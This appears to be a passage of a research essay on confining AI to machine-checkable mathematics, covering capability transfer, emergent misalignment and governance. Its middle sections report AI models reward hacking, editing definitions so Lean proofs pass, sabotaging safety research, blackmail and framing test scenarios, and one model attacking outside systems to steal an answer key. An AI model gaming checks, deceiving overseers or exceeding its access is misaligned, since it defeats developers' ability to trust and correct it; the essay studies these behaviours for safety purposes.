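Training on exercises alone did not transfer to these tasks overall, and the version with textbook tools transferred very little. Within mathematics, transfer was nearly complete. The version with tools gained 29.9 points on probability and statistics problems, although it had not trained on textbooks in those subjects.

The model studied mostly because Kong and colleagues rewarded studying separately. When they rewarded only correct proofs, the share of attempts in which the model opened the textbook fell from 36.9% to 6.7%, probably because the model had learned to solve more problems unaided. When they also rewarded textbook use and had a second AI judge rate each use, the share was 58.4%. A confined AI trained only on whether Lean accepts its proofs would not receive that extra reward. Its training would be closest to the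 version that rewarded only correct proofs, though Kong and colleagues used an AI judge instead of a proof checker.

Other researchers report better transfer when the mathematics training involves tools. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes agents that learned to use a code interpreter by solving mathematics problems and then used it effectively in other kinds of reasoning. However, the agents were using the same tool in a new field, and operating an unfamiliar tool is a harder test.

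The largest gains on long tasks came from training on code. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. It improved on all six outside benchmarks. Its success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on 113 tasks that involved adding new features to existing programs, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on 89 command-line tasks.

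The benchmark least like the training tasks was SWE-Marathon, in which the model has to build complete software systems, with up to ten hours allowed for some of them. The model completed 5 of the 20 tasks after training, compared with 1 before. Four extra successes are weak evidence by themselves, because chance alone would produce an improvement at least that large about 9% of the time. The combined improvement across the benchmarks is much too large to be due to chance, and it counts against Ngo's hope that a model would stay unable to do long tasks if nobody trained it on them, although the training tasks could already take many steps.

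When Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts from before and after training, they found new working habits. The trained model rechecked every requirement, tested what the user had asked for instead of what it had built, and protected features that already worked. In one task it had to write a decompressor but had no compressed files to test it on, so it first wrote a compressor and checked that decompressing the output restored the original files. The training set contained no compression tasks.

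Reinforcement should build this kind of general habit, which would help an AI carry out almost any long plan. But Mehta and colleagues mainly read attempts at tasks that the model had newly solved, where they were most likely to find improvement. Surge AI also built the training tasks and has an interest in showing that they work. All six benchmarks involve work at a computer, so they don't show whether the habits would help with other tasks, such as negotiating a contract.

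The same group had earlier trained a model on office tasks that used several tools and involved no software engineering. The model's success rate on one coding benchmark rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Like Hu and colleagues' results, this shows transfer into a checkable field from outside it.

Developers can train a capable agent directly, without relying on transfer. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulations of more than 150 kinds of online service. The model has to carry out a user's instructions over several turns and recover when a tool fails, and it is scored on the final state of the simulated service. A rule that allowed any training with automatic scoring would therefore allow a developer to train an AI to send messages, move money or change records. Developers who want to limit training have to restrict what the tasks are about as well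 as how they are scored.

### Separating new ability from ability the model already had

A model that scores higher after training may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at something it could already do. According to Mehta and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is of the second kind. Training makes the model choose good solutions more often, but the base model would also have produced many of them given enough attempts.

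For example, suppose a base model succeeds at a task on 5% of its attempts and the trained model succeeds on 50%. In 100 independent attempts, the base model would have a 1 − 0.95^100 chance of succeeding at least once, or more than 99%. It already had the ability before training, and more attempts would have revealed it. If the base model failed in all of 10,000 attempts, training would be a much better explanation for the trained model's success.

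Kimi seems to have had much of the necessary ability before training. Its median failed attempt on the feature-building benchmark still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model mostly had the knowledge it needed and learned from training how to finish the work.

Greater reliability can make an AI far more dangerous even if it learns no new kind of step. If a plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the plan about 0.6% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes the plan about 61% of the time. Outside a test, repeated attempts don't make up for low reliability, because an AI that sends a suspicious message to a guard may not get a second try.

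The distinction also limits what these experiments can show about Yudkowsky's prediction. Every model in them was trained on human writing, which is full of tools, plans and manipulation, before it was trained on mathematics or code. If such a model becomes better at manipulating people after training on proofs, that training may only have made it better at using what it had already learned from human writing. To test whether proofs alone can teach such skills, researchers would have to train a network from scratch on formal mathematics, with no human prose. They could then see whether it learned an unrelated skill faster than an untrained network of the same design.

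### Narrow provers and general ones

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, was fairly close to the design Yudkowsky had in mind. It combined a language model with the AlphaZero method to search for proofs in Lean. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, though some took days.

AlphaProof shows that a specialised prover can do impressive mathematics, but not that such a prover would stay narrow. Its output was a proof in Lean, so it could not have shown skill at negotiation or anything else. In Yudkowsky's comparison, it was like a driver given only red cars, whose ability to drive blue ones was never tested. Its language model had also learned from existing text, so it is a less pure case than a prover trained on mathematics alone.

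General models have since taken over much of this work. For example, the agents that translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean were copies of Claude, which also writes emails and ordinary programs. Because Claude had learned from ordinary human writing too, this is little evidence about whether proving theorems creates general ability. It does show that a system good at formal proofs can keep a large project going for 11 days. Ngo had hoped that an AI could be very good at science without this skill.

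A developer who wants a narrow prover would therefore have to give up the easiest way to build a strong one. Nobody knows how much the developer would lose, because companies have had little reason to find out how strong a specialised prover could become.

### A protocol for measuring transfer

Researchers could measure transfer in a confined AI as follows:

1. Choose the outside tests before training begins, and arrange them by distance from the training tasks.
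2. Make three copies of one base model. Train the first only on proofs that Lean checks, train the second for as long on giving answers in the required form, and leave the third alone.
3. Give all three copies the same tests, tools and time, and run each test several times.
4. Give the untrained copy many extra attempts at any task that only the proof-trained copy solves.
5. Train fresh copies of all three briefly on some outside tasks, and compare how quickly they improve.

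*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) trains agents on 13 kinds of puzzle that a program can check. It tests them first on harder puzzles of the same kinds, then on ten kinds withheld from training, and finally on benchmarks from other fields. *MENTOR* (2025) trains agents to use tools in mathematics and then tests them with an unfamiliar search tool. For confinement, the tests furthest from the training tasks should include a job that takes days and a simulated negotiation.

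The copy that practises only the form of its answers would reveal false transfer, such as the jump in Huan and colleagues' planning test. The brief extra training would show whether the AI could quickly learn an ability it doesn't yet display. None of this would show whether bad habits spread along with the skills, which needs separate tests.

Here is how the calculation might go, with invented success rates:

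| | Untrained copy | Proof-trained copy | Copy trained only on form |
|---|---|---|---|
| New theorems | 40% | 70% | 42% |
| Day-long computer tasks | 20% | 26% | 23% |

Proof training adds 30 points inside mathematics and 6 outside it, so the apparent transfer ratio is 6/30, or 0.2. But 2 of the points inside mathematics and 3 of those outside come from learning the form of the answers. Without them, the ratio is 3/28, or about 0.11, so nearly half of the apparent transfer was not a transfer of skill.

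Small tests would leave these figures very uncertain. With 100 computer tasks per copy, the 6-point gain has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the simple ratio could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take roughly 1,600 tasks per copy, or somewhat fewer if every copy attempted the same ones. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, and tests of long work are expensive to build and run. The abilities that matter most for confinement are therefore the hardest to measure precisely.

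A low ratio doesn't mean that an AI is safe. If a longer training run added 50 points in mathematics and 8 in other fields, the ratio would fall from 0.2 to 0.16, but the AI would still have become more capable outside mathematics. The ratio can also mislead when a model gains little in its own field. For Hu and colleagues' 18 models it would be about −1.1, mainly because they gained less than 3 points in their own fields. Developers should therefore set limits on the scores in other fields, and use the ratio to predict when further training might reach those limits.

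They would also have to repeat the tests as the prover improved. Yudkowsky thought an AI trained only on mathematics would probably be safe at a modest level of general intelligence, but he worried more about one at Einstein's level. Kong and colleagues trained their model for only 50 steps, and the models in the two 2025 studies were small, so these results can't rule out a sharp increase in transfer in a much stronger prover.

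## Testing whether misbehaviour learned on checkable tasks carries over

Training on proofs and programs could also teach an AI to cheat, and the cheating might carry over to other work. This matters less while people use the AI only as a prover, because a sound checker rejects bad proofs even if the AI tends to cheat. It matters a great deal if the developer later gives the same AI work that nobody can check, which developers will be tempted to do because the strongest provers are now general models.

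### Insecure code and harmful advice

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with a security flaw and not mentioning it. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time. For example, it recommended fraud to someone who wanted money quickly and said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on a narrow fault leads to misbehaviour in unrelated areas.

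To find the cause, the researchers trained other copies of the model. They trained one on the same requests with secure code as the answers, and it showed no misalignment. They trained another on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. It showed no misalignment either, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The original model seems to have learned from the assistant hiding a flaw from someone who trusted it.

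The amount and variety of training data also mattered, since 500 different examples produced little misalignment. In another version, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger. The resulting model misbehaved only when the trigger was present, so an evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have missed the problem.

### Cheating on coding tasks

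Betley and colleagues wrote the bad behaviour into the training examples. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, reported a similar effect in models that earned rewards by cheating. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as making a test pass when the program doesn't work.

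The researchers told a model that certain cheats existed, either in its prompt or through training on invented documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where those cheats worked. Afterwards they gave the model six tests of misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes its own versions of two of them. In one, the model learns that its developers may soon install a monitor that can detect misalignment, and it has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. In the other, it works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague. An AI classifier checks each transcript for misbehaviour.

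The models that had learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Preventing the cheating, adding safety training on a wide range of situations, and *inoculation prompting* all reduced this spread. Inoculation prompting, which Jose and Stastny describe as the most reliable of the measures tested, means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable on this task. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer leads to other misbehaviour. This fits the result with the teaching examples, where the user had also asked for the bad code. Strict orders not to cheat made sabotage and lying more likely, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

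### Why the replications disagree

Other researchers have found the cheating easy to reproduce, but not the wider misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the models learned to cheat even when the prompt described the cheats and asked them not to use them. But misalignment varied between models, and even between runs of one model. Olmo-7B, a small model, framed its colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another with a different random seed. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, barely changed when the prompt described the cheats.

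Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution could not pass. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it eventually cheated nearly every time and became more misaligned. With inoculation prompts, models that cheated scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Closing the loopholes also prevented the increase in misalignment. Jose and Stastny note, however, that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

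Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that describe cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with their 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it.

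Another team found almost no wider misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a more varied set of coding tasks with loopholes, without telling the models what the loopholes were. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes cheated on unfamiliar tasks. Their misalignment scores on Anthropic's six tests were near zero, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training. Prompts that called cheating unsafe and unacceptable made no difference. Both models did become misaligned when the team fine-tuned them on bad examples, as Betley and colleagues had done. One commenter knew of several private attempts to produce wider misalignment through reinforcement learning that had failed and gone unpublished. If there are many such failures, the published studies exaggerate how common the effect is.

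But low scores on tests like these don't show that a model is safe. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments with known loopholes. In simulated security exercises, the model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks. The trained model seemed aligned, though, when there was no sign of a grader and misbehaving couldn't earn a high score. It had apparently learned to pursue scores, which a test for general malice would miss.

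### Competing explanations

Each explanation of emergent misalignment predicts something different about a prover that learns to cheat.

Betley and colleagues suggested that a model trained on insecure code takes on a malicious character. If so, a cheating prover might misbehave almost anywhere. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes evidence that could support this. It reports that Soligo and colleagues found similar internal patterns in models trained on different bad data, and could use these patterns to suppress misbehaviour across models.

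*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that fine-tuning breaks the controls developers have added, so the model returns to its default behaviour. A comparison by Betley and colleagues counts against a simple version of this explanation. The insecure-code model refused malicious requests much more often than a *jailbroken* model, whose refusals had been deliberately removed, but it did worse on several other tests of misalignment.

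Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that how much misbehaviour carries over to a question depends on how close the question is to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal activity on each of 822 questions with its activity on the training examples. After fine-tuning, the closer questions tended to draw more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. Averaging the answers in groups of up to 20 probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single questions.

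They also found that rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning bad medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. In another test, they identified the internal pattern associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model more misaligned, which is hard to explain if all such models share one malicious character.

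If Li and colleagues are right, a model that learned to cheat at proofs should misbehave more when programming than in casual conversation. But they studied models that imitated bad examples, and reinforcement learning may work differently.

Misalignment may be harder to reverse than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned again.

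### Whether proof checkers prevent the habit

If cheating during training leads to misbehaviour elsewhere, a grader that is harder to cheat should help. David Dalrymple told ARIA in November 2025 that feedback from a proof kernel is much harder to game than feedback from tests, because the AI has to prove that its code is correct in every case. He gave this as a reason to train on proofs and cited no experiment.

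The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Reinforcement strengthens only behaviour that earns a reward. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 10% of its attempts and tries a cheat in 0.1%. If the cheat always works, about 1% of the rewarded attempts are cheats. That share rises to 100% if the problem has no honest solution, and falls to zero if the checker blocks the cheat.

Jose and Stastny's wrong tests left the model with no honest way to earn the reward, which probably helped it learn to cheat. Asking a model to prove a false statement in Lean would create the same problem. For example, the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero has no valid proof. Developers can reduce the pressure to cheat by also rewarding a proof that the statement is false.

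Training with Lean has already produced cheating, though. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes one case. About 80 steps into reinforcement learning, the model's pass rate on proofs shot up. The grader checked that Lean accepted the file and that the text of the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could still change the surrounding material, including definitions that affect the theorem's meaning. The team added a stricter check, resumed training from step 80, and compared the models trained with and without it on 1,024 problems.

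| What the submission had to pass | Model that learned to cheat | Model trained with the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The stricter check also finds no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Of the cheating model's 999 submissions that passed the original checks, 713 (71%) failed the stricter check. The other model's failure rate was 29%. Closing the loopholes therefore reduced cheating and produced a better prover.

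This partly supports Dalrymple. The loopholes were in the checks around the theorem. Comparator, which matches the submitted theorem against one that people wrote separately, can close many of them. But a prover can also exploit faults in Lean itself. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited a flaw in Lean 4.9.0, and the kernel bugs of summer 2026 could have let provers earn rewards by cheating in the same way.

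LongCat's figures cover only cheating on proofs, so they don't show whether it led to misbehaviour elsewhere. Researchers could test this by training three copies of one model on the same programming problems, grading one copy with tests, another with a strict proof checker and the third with a proof checker that has LongCat's loopholes. They would then run Anthropic's six tests on all three. If only the strictly checked copy stayed well behaved, that would be strong evidence for Dalrymple's claim.

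### Gaming the statement

The biggest remaining opportunity for gaming is the statement to be proved, because the kernel can't check whether the statement matches what people meant. If the AI writes both the statement and the proof, it can earn more reward by making the statement easier to prove.

LongCat learned to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean, but its translations sometimes changed a problem's meaning. The team used another AI to judge the translations and filter out the bad ones. With up to eight attempts per problem and feedback from its tools, LongCat scored 100% on some translation benchmarks. But the team graded those benchmarks with the same kinds of check that had selected the training examples, so the AI judge could wrongly accept the same bad translations in both training and the final test.

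A model can learn a similar habit from weak specifications that people wrote. Under the file compressor's original requirement, for example, a program that changes nothing would earn the full reward, and it is much easier to prove correct than a real compressor. After thousands of tasks like this, the model may learn to look for the least work the wording allows, and even a perfect kernel would not discourage that.

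It is unclear whether this habit would lead to wider misalignment. The model hides nothing by submitting such a program, which makes it less like the insecure code. Developers could also apply the idea behind inoculation. If they openly asked for the most useless program the specification allows, as they might when reviewing the specification, the model would be doing what they asked by writing one.

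### Safe proofs from an unsafe prover

Suppose a prover cheats in 400 of 1,000 submissions. If the statements are right and the checker is sound, the checker rejects all 400. People can safely use the other 600, and the cheating has wasted only time and computing power.

Now suppose a power company has the same model write 1,000 safety reports, and 400 are misleading. If reviewers catch 90% of the misleading reports, the company accepts the remaining 640, including 40 misleading ones that no checker can identify.

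Qi and colleagues trained a model whose written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy whatever was grading it. This desire is useful when the grader is a sound proof checker that the model can't tamper with, because only a valid proof will pass. Elsewhere, the same desire led the model to give advice on making biological weapons. Even if it were used only to write proofs, the model would need to run on a secure machine, because checking a proof doesn't reveal what the model did to produce it.

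A long record of accepted proofs shows that a model can prove theorems, but it is no reason to trust the model with other work. A model whose only goal is a high score would have the same record as one whose goal is to help the people it works for.

### What to measure before giving a prover other work

An evaluator should start with the training records. They can run a stricter checker on a sample of rewarded attempts to estimate how often training rewarded cheating, as LongCat's team did after the jump in its pass rate.

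They should then compare the prover with the model it started from, and with a copy trained on the same tasks with every known loophole closed. Without that copy, they might blame cheating for changes that any further training would cause. In one of Golechha and colleagues' experiments, even the model that had no chance to cheat became slightly more misaligned.

Results for each behaviour should be reported separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and warns that a single rate can make a loss of ability look like misalignment. The Olmo-7B run that framed its colleague in 65% of trials averaged only 12.8% across six tests, and the framing test accounted for nearly 11 of those points. An evaluator who saw only the average would badly underestimate the risk of using that model in an office.

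The tests should also resemble the new job, so a prover that will manage computers should be tested on managing computers. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that alignment training based on chat had been enough for models used mainly in chat, but not for models that use tools. Some tests should include Lean files, visible scores or other features of the prover's training, in case one of them triggers misbehaviour. Others should have no permitted solution, to show whether the prover gives up or breaks the rules. Anthropic added a test of this kind after its usual audits gave no warning of the misalignment behind the 2026 break-ins.

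Evaluators should test the prover on cheats it has never seen, both with and without asking it to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that training on one set of cheats made GPT-OSS models use new cheats more often in both cases. Qwen models did so only when asked, so a test without the request would have missed what they had learned.

The hardest thing to measure is whether the prover behaves well only because it expects a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy reads that graders reward finishing a task by any means, while the company's leaders want honesty. The other reads the reverse. Both then get a task that they can finish only by breaking a promise. If the first copy broke the promise in 60% of trials and the second in 10%, the 50-point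 gap would show that the model's honesty depends heavily on what it thinks graders reward.

Højmark and colleagues tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and found a small gap in the early versions and a large one in the later versions. In a similar test of coding style, the gap was 86 points for a version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, compared with 33 for the original. Jose and Stastny found that invented documents don't always change a model as deeply as its answers suggest, so the method may miss some cases.

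Finally, evaluators need enough trials to detect rare misbehaviour. If a prover misbehaves in none of 100 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time. In a job with 10,000 decisions a day, that rate would mean about 300 bad decisions daily. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean trials for each kind of situation that worries the developer. For some jobs, it may be cheaper to keep the prover on theorems and train a different model for the job.

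## Whether developers would keep to the restriction

A developer who restricts a prover to theorems has to keep to that restriction while customers ask for more and rivals supply it. Hubinger addresses this problem with his criterion of performance competitiveness, which is whether an AI would do the jobs people want from advanced AI. He compares a safe but uncompetitive proposal to doing nothing, since neither would directly cause a catastrophe or change what happens anyway. He thinks the competitiveness of narrow systems depends on whether truly general AI is feasible and whether the economy needs it.

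By August 2026 Claude could write emails and ordinary programs, and could also translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. A developer that keeps to formally verifiable domains therefore has to compete with systems at least that general.

### What a general rival can sell

A confined AI could cut the work on the hospital's drug-dose program from 100 days to 73, and even an infinitely fast one could not get it below 70. A general AI that halved the time for everything except the ward trial would finish in 55 days.

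The hospital could also get both speed and proof by asking the general AI to write proved code, summarise interviews with nurses and sketch the screens. An unconfined developer can sell everything that a confined one sells, and much more. The confined developer would have to withdraw its chat assistants, office agents and any coding tool that supplies code without a proof.

A specialist developer might still win customers by being cheaper or better at proofs, but the strongest provers are now general-purpose models. It can't easily win customers by being more trustworthy either, because a proof is equally good whoever wrote it. A buyer who wants only the proof has no reason to pay extra for one from a careful company.

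### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that demand for general agents is weaker than it looks. Customers value an AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability, so companies can build a bounded system for each task. When customers want something new, AI tools can help build another system. Drexler called the full collection "comprehensive AI services" and concluded that self-modifying general agents would add no compelling value to it.

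Separate services have safety advantages too. Developers can test each part by itself, compare proposals from competing systems, and have one system look for faults in another's work. Drexler also expected senior decision makers to keep making strategic choices, because quality matters more than speed there and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

But the services Drexler describes are bounded by task, and the restriction would rule out most of them. His main example is a translator, which could know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry and still only translate text. The restriction would exclude it because no program can prove that a translation is faithful. Even if Drexler is right that bounded services could meet most demand, a developer confined to machine-checkable work could offer only a few of them.

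AI development has also moved toward general-purpose models. A single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and companies adapt it to each job with instructions or some extra training. The adapted model often keeps its other abilities, so a company can widen its job just by changing the instructions.

Drexler thought people would probably build artificial general intelligence "unless actively prevented", partly because advanced services would make it easier to build. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he considered agents that pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, especially difficult to deal with. An owner who wants profit without supervising anything has a reason to prefer such an agent to a collection of separate tools. Drexler also doubted that anyone could confine most of the world's AI capability,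 which would mean that confined systems always have unconfined competitors.

### Proposals that would permit only narrower tools

Several recent proposals would limit general AI but allow more controllable tools. None of them would base the limit on whether a machine can check the AI's output.

Tegmark comes closest with his plan to extract verified software from networks that nobody deploys. In his 2025 talk he presented it as a better choice than racing to build superintelligence, but proposed no way to enforce it.

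In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025), Aguirre proposes banning AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Its chapter *Engineering the future* calls everything short of that combination "Tool AI" and gives the Go program AlphaGo as a capable but narrow example. AlphaProof would presumably also count as Tool AI. A coding agent that works alone for days on any project might not, even if every program it wrote came with a proof. Aguirre would allow a very capable general AI that only answers questions, but confinement to verifiable domains would exclude it. He also wants governments to fund AI tools that rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form, so his plan would make extensive use of provers.

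He argues that people would lose surprisingly little and that the AI industry would stay enormous, because companies would make smaller systems better and more specialised. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer. His claim about the industry is plausible for Tool AI as he defines it, since companies could go on selling general assistants, but it is much less reassuring for a developer who can sell only proofs and verified programs.

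To enforce the ban, Keep The Future Human proposes tracking computing power and capping it through law and hardware. An agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it for systems with provable safety guarantees. The proposal would also make developers of highly general, capable and autonomous AI strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Victims could claim the whole amount from any one of the companies responsible.

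Liability would discourage ordinary accidents better than disasters. Suppose that releasing such a system would earn a company an extra $2 billion a year but carry a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so the release is a bad bargain for the world. But if the company has only $100 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $1 billion a year, and it would still expect to profit. If victims could also sue other companies, they could recover more, but the amount would still be limited.

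The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's governance team. It proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. The plan makes an exception for safe, application-specific AI, with self-driving cars as its example, but doesn't mention mathematics or code.

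Whether a new prover was legal would therefore depend mainly on how much computation its training took. DeepSeek-R1, a general model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so building a prover on a new model of that size would break the treaty. People could still use existing general models for open-ended work. Confinement would instead allow the large prover and stop the open-ended work.

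### How inspectors could check

Inspectors can check how much computing a developer does much more easily than what the computing is for. They can count chips and estimate how many operations the chips perform, but a chip looks much the same whether the AI running on it is searching for a proof or drafting a contract. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to begin by working out whether chips are training a new AI or running an existing one. To enforce confinement, inspectors would also need to know what the existing AI was producing.

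Inspectors could check whether a developer keeps to the restriction by controlling what leaves its data centre. The data centre could send every result through a machine that runs a proof checker, and the inspectors could confirm that nothing leaves by another route. They would also have to read the specifications. If a specification said only that a program must print some text, a program that printed a marketing plan would pass.

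Companies may not want to show inspectors their code. Ammann's 2026 programme thesis for ARIA suggests building on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which can convince an outsider that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. She says these methods need further work, and that outsiders also need a reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question.

### Confining one untrusted model

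The weakest form of the policy restricts a single model. If a developer's newest model behaves badly in tests while an older one seems safe, the developer could use the new model only for proofs and the old one for everything else. It would lose only the new model's advantage on that other work, and it would gain some safety even if no other company did the same.

For the rule to hold, the developer needs a secure machine, statements that people have written or reviewed, and someone outside the product team with the power to refuse exceptions. The pressure for exceptions will depend on how much better the new model is than the old one. Few people will mind using the old model for planning if the new one is only slightly better at it, but if the new one could do a month's planning in a day, staff will be tempted to use it whenever a deadline is close.

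If developers began to relax the restriction, the early signs would be small. Staff might ask the model to explain its proof, then to suggest what to prove next, and then to draft the specification. A more serious sign would be managers declaring the model trustworthy because thousands of its proofs had passed. Developers could detect some of this by counting the results people accepted without a proof each week, provided they logged conversations with the model as well as files.

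### Confining everything a company deploys

A company could instead apply the rule to all its models. It would then need enough income from proofs and verified software to pay for training, or investors willing to accept much lower sales. Specialised markets such as cryptography and chip design might support a small company, but are less likely to support one trying to keep up with the largest general models.

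The restriction would also have to cover the developer's own staff. Anthropic's limits on AI research applied to customers, while Claude wrote most of the code the company merged. If the restriction likewise covered only customers, a developer could stop selling open-ended AI and still use it to build a stronger model.

Competitors could share some of the costs. Song and colleagues list certain verification mechanisms among the safety advances that rivals have an interest in sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Shared checkers and libraries would make proofs cheaper, but they wouldn't replace the income from products a company had withdrawn.

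A voluntary rule is especially fragile if it is meant to confine every leading company. Suppose five companies adopt it, and each has an independent 5% chance of abandoning it in any year. The chance that all five still follow it after five years is 0.95^25, or about 28%. If the yearly chance is 1%, it is about 78%. The real odds would probably be worse than independent chances suggest, because the first company to leave would take customers from the others and give them a reason to leave too.

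Outsiders could watch for signs that a developer is loosening the restriction, such as exempting large customers or calling output "verified" when it has only been tested. They could also compare the developer's sales forecasts with the size of the market for proofs. If it is raising money by promising growth that only general AI could deliver, it has probably begun planning to sell general AI.

### Confinement by treaty

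A treaty could remove much of the competitive pressure, but it needs the most cooperation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their plan therefore includes export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt a forbidden project.

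It also requires governments to find existing chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second without stopping, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, but only about a week to pass 10^22, the point at which a training run needs approval. A small team could therefore do the smaller regulated training runs without an inspector on site.

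Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. To keep the most capable legal AI at the same level, governments would have to lower the training limit from 10^24 to 10^22 in a little over four years. The main reason for restricting research is to keep the limits from weakening in this way.

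Governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But interviews would miss work that a researcher gave to an AI and chose not to mention. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more invasive. AI already writes most of one leading company's code, so that warning may soon apply.

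Exempting mathematics would also make the treaty easier to leave. If countries could train very large provers in sealed facilities, one that wanted to leave would already have a powerful AI, probably with general abilities, and would only need to open the facility. Scher and colleagues worry that leaving existing chips in place would let a country break out quickly, and a trained model would save it even more time.

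Signs of a failing treaty would include chip purchases or electricity use that declared facilities don't account for, and leading researchers who stop publishing without saying where they work. Governments might also classify more and more projects as application-specific, or leave the training limit unchanged as algorithms improve.

Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI* starts by supposing that the desire to stop is already widespread and powerful. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. These measures could give inspectors some practice before any country has to give up a system it wants. ARIA judged in 2026 that early agreement even on its gatekeeper had become less likely.
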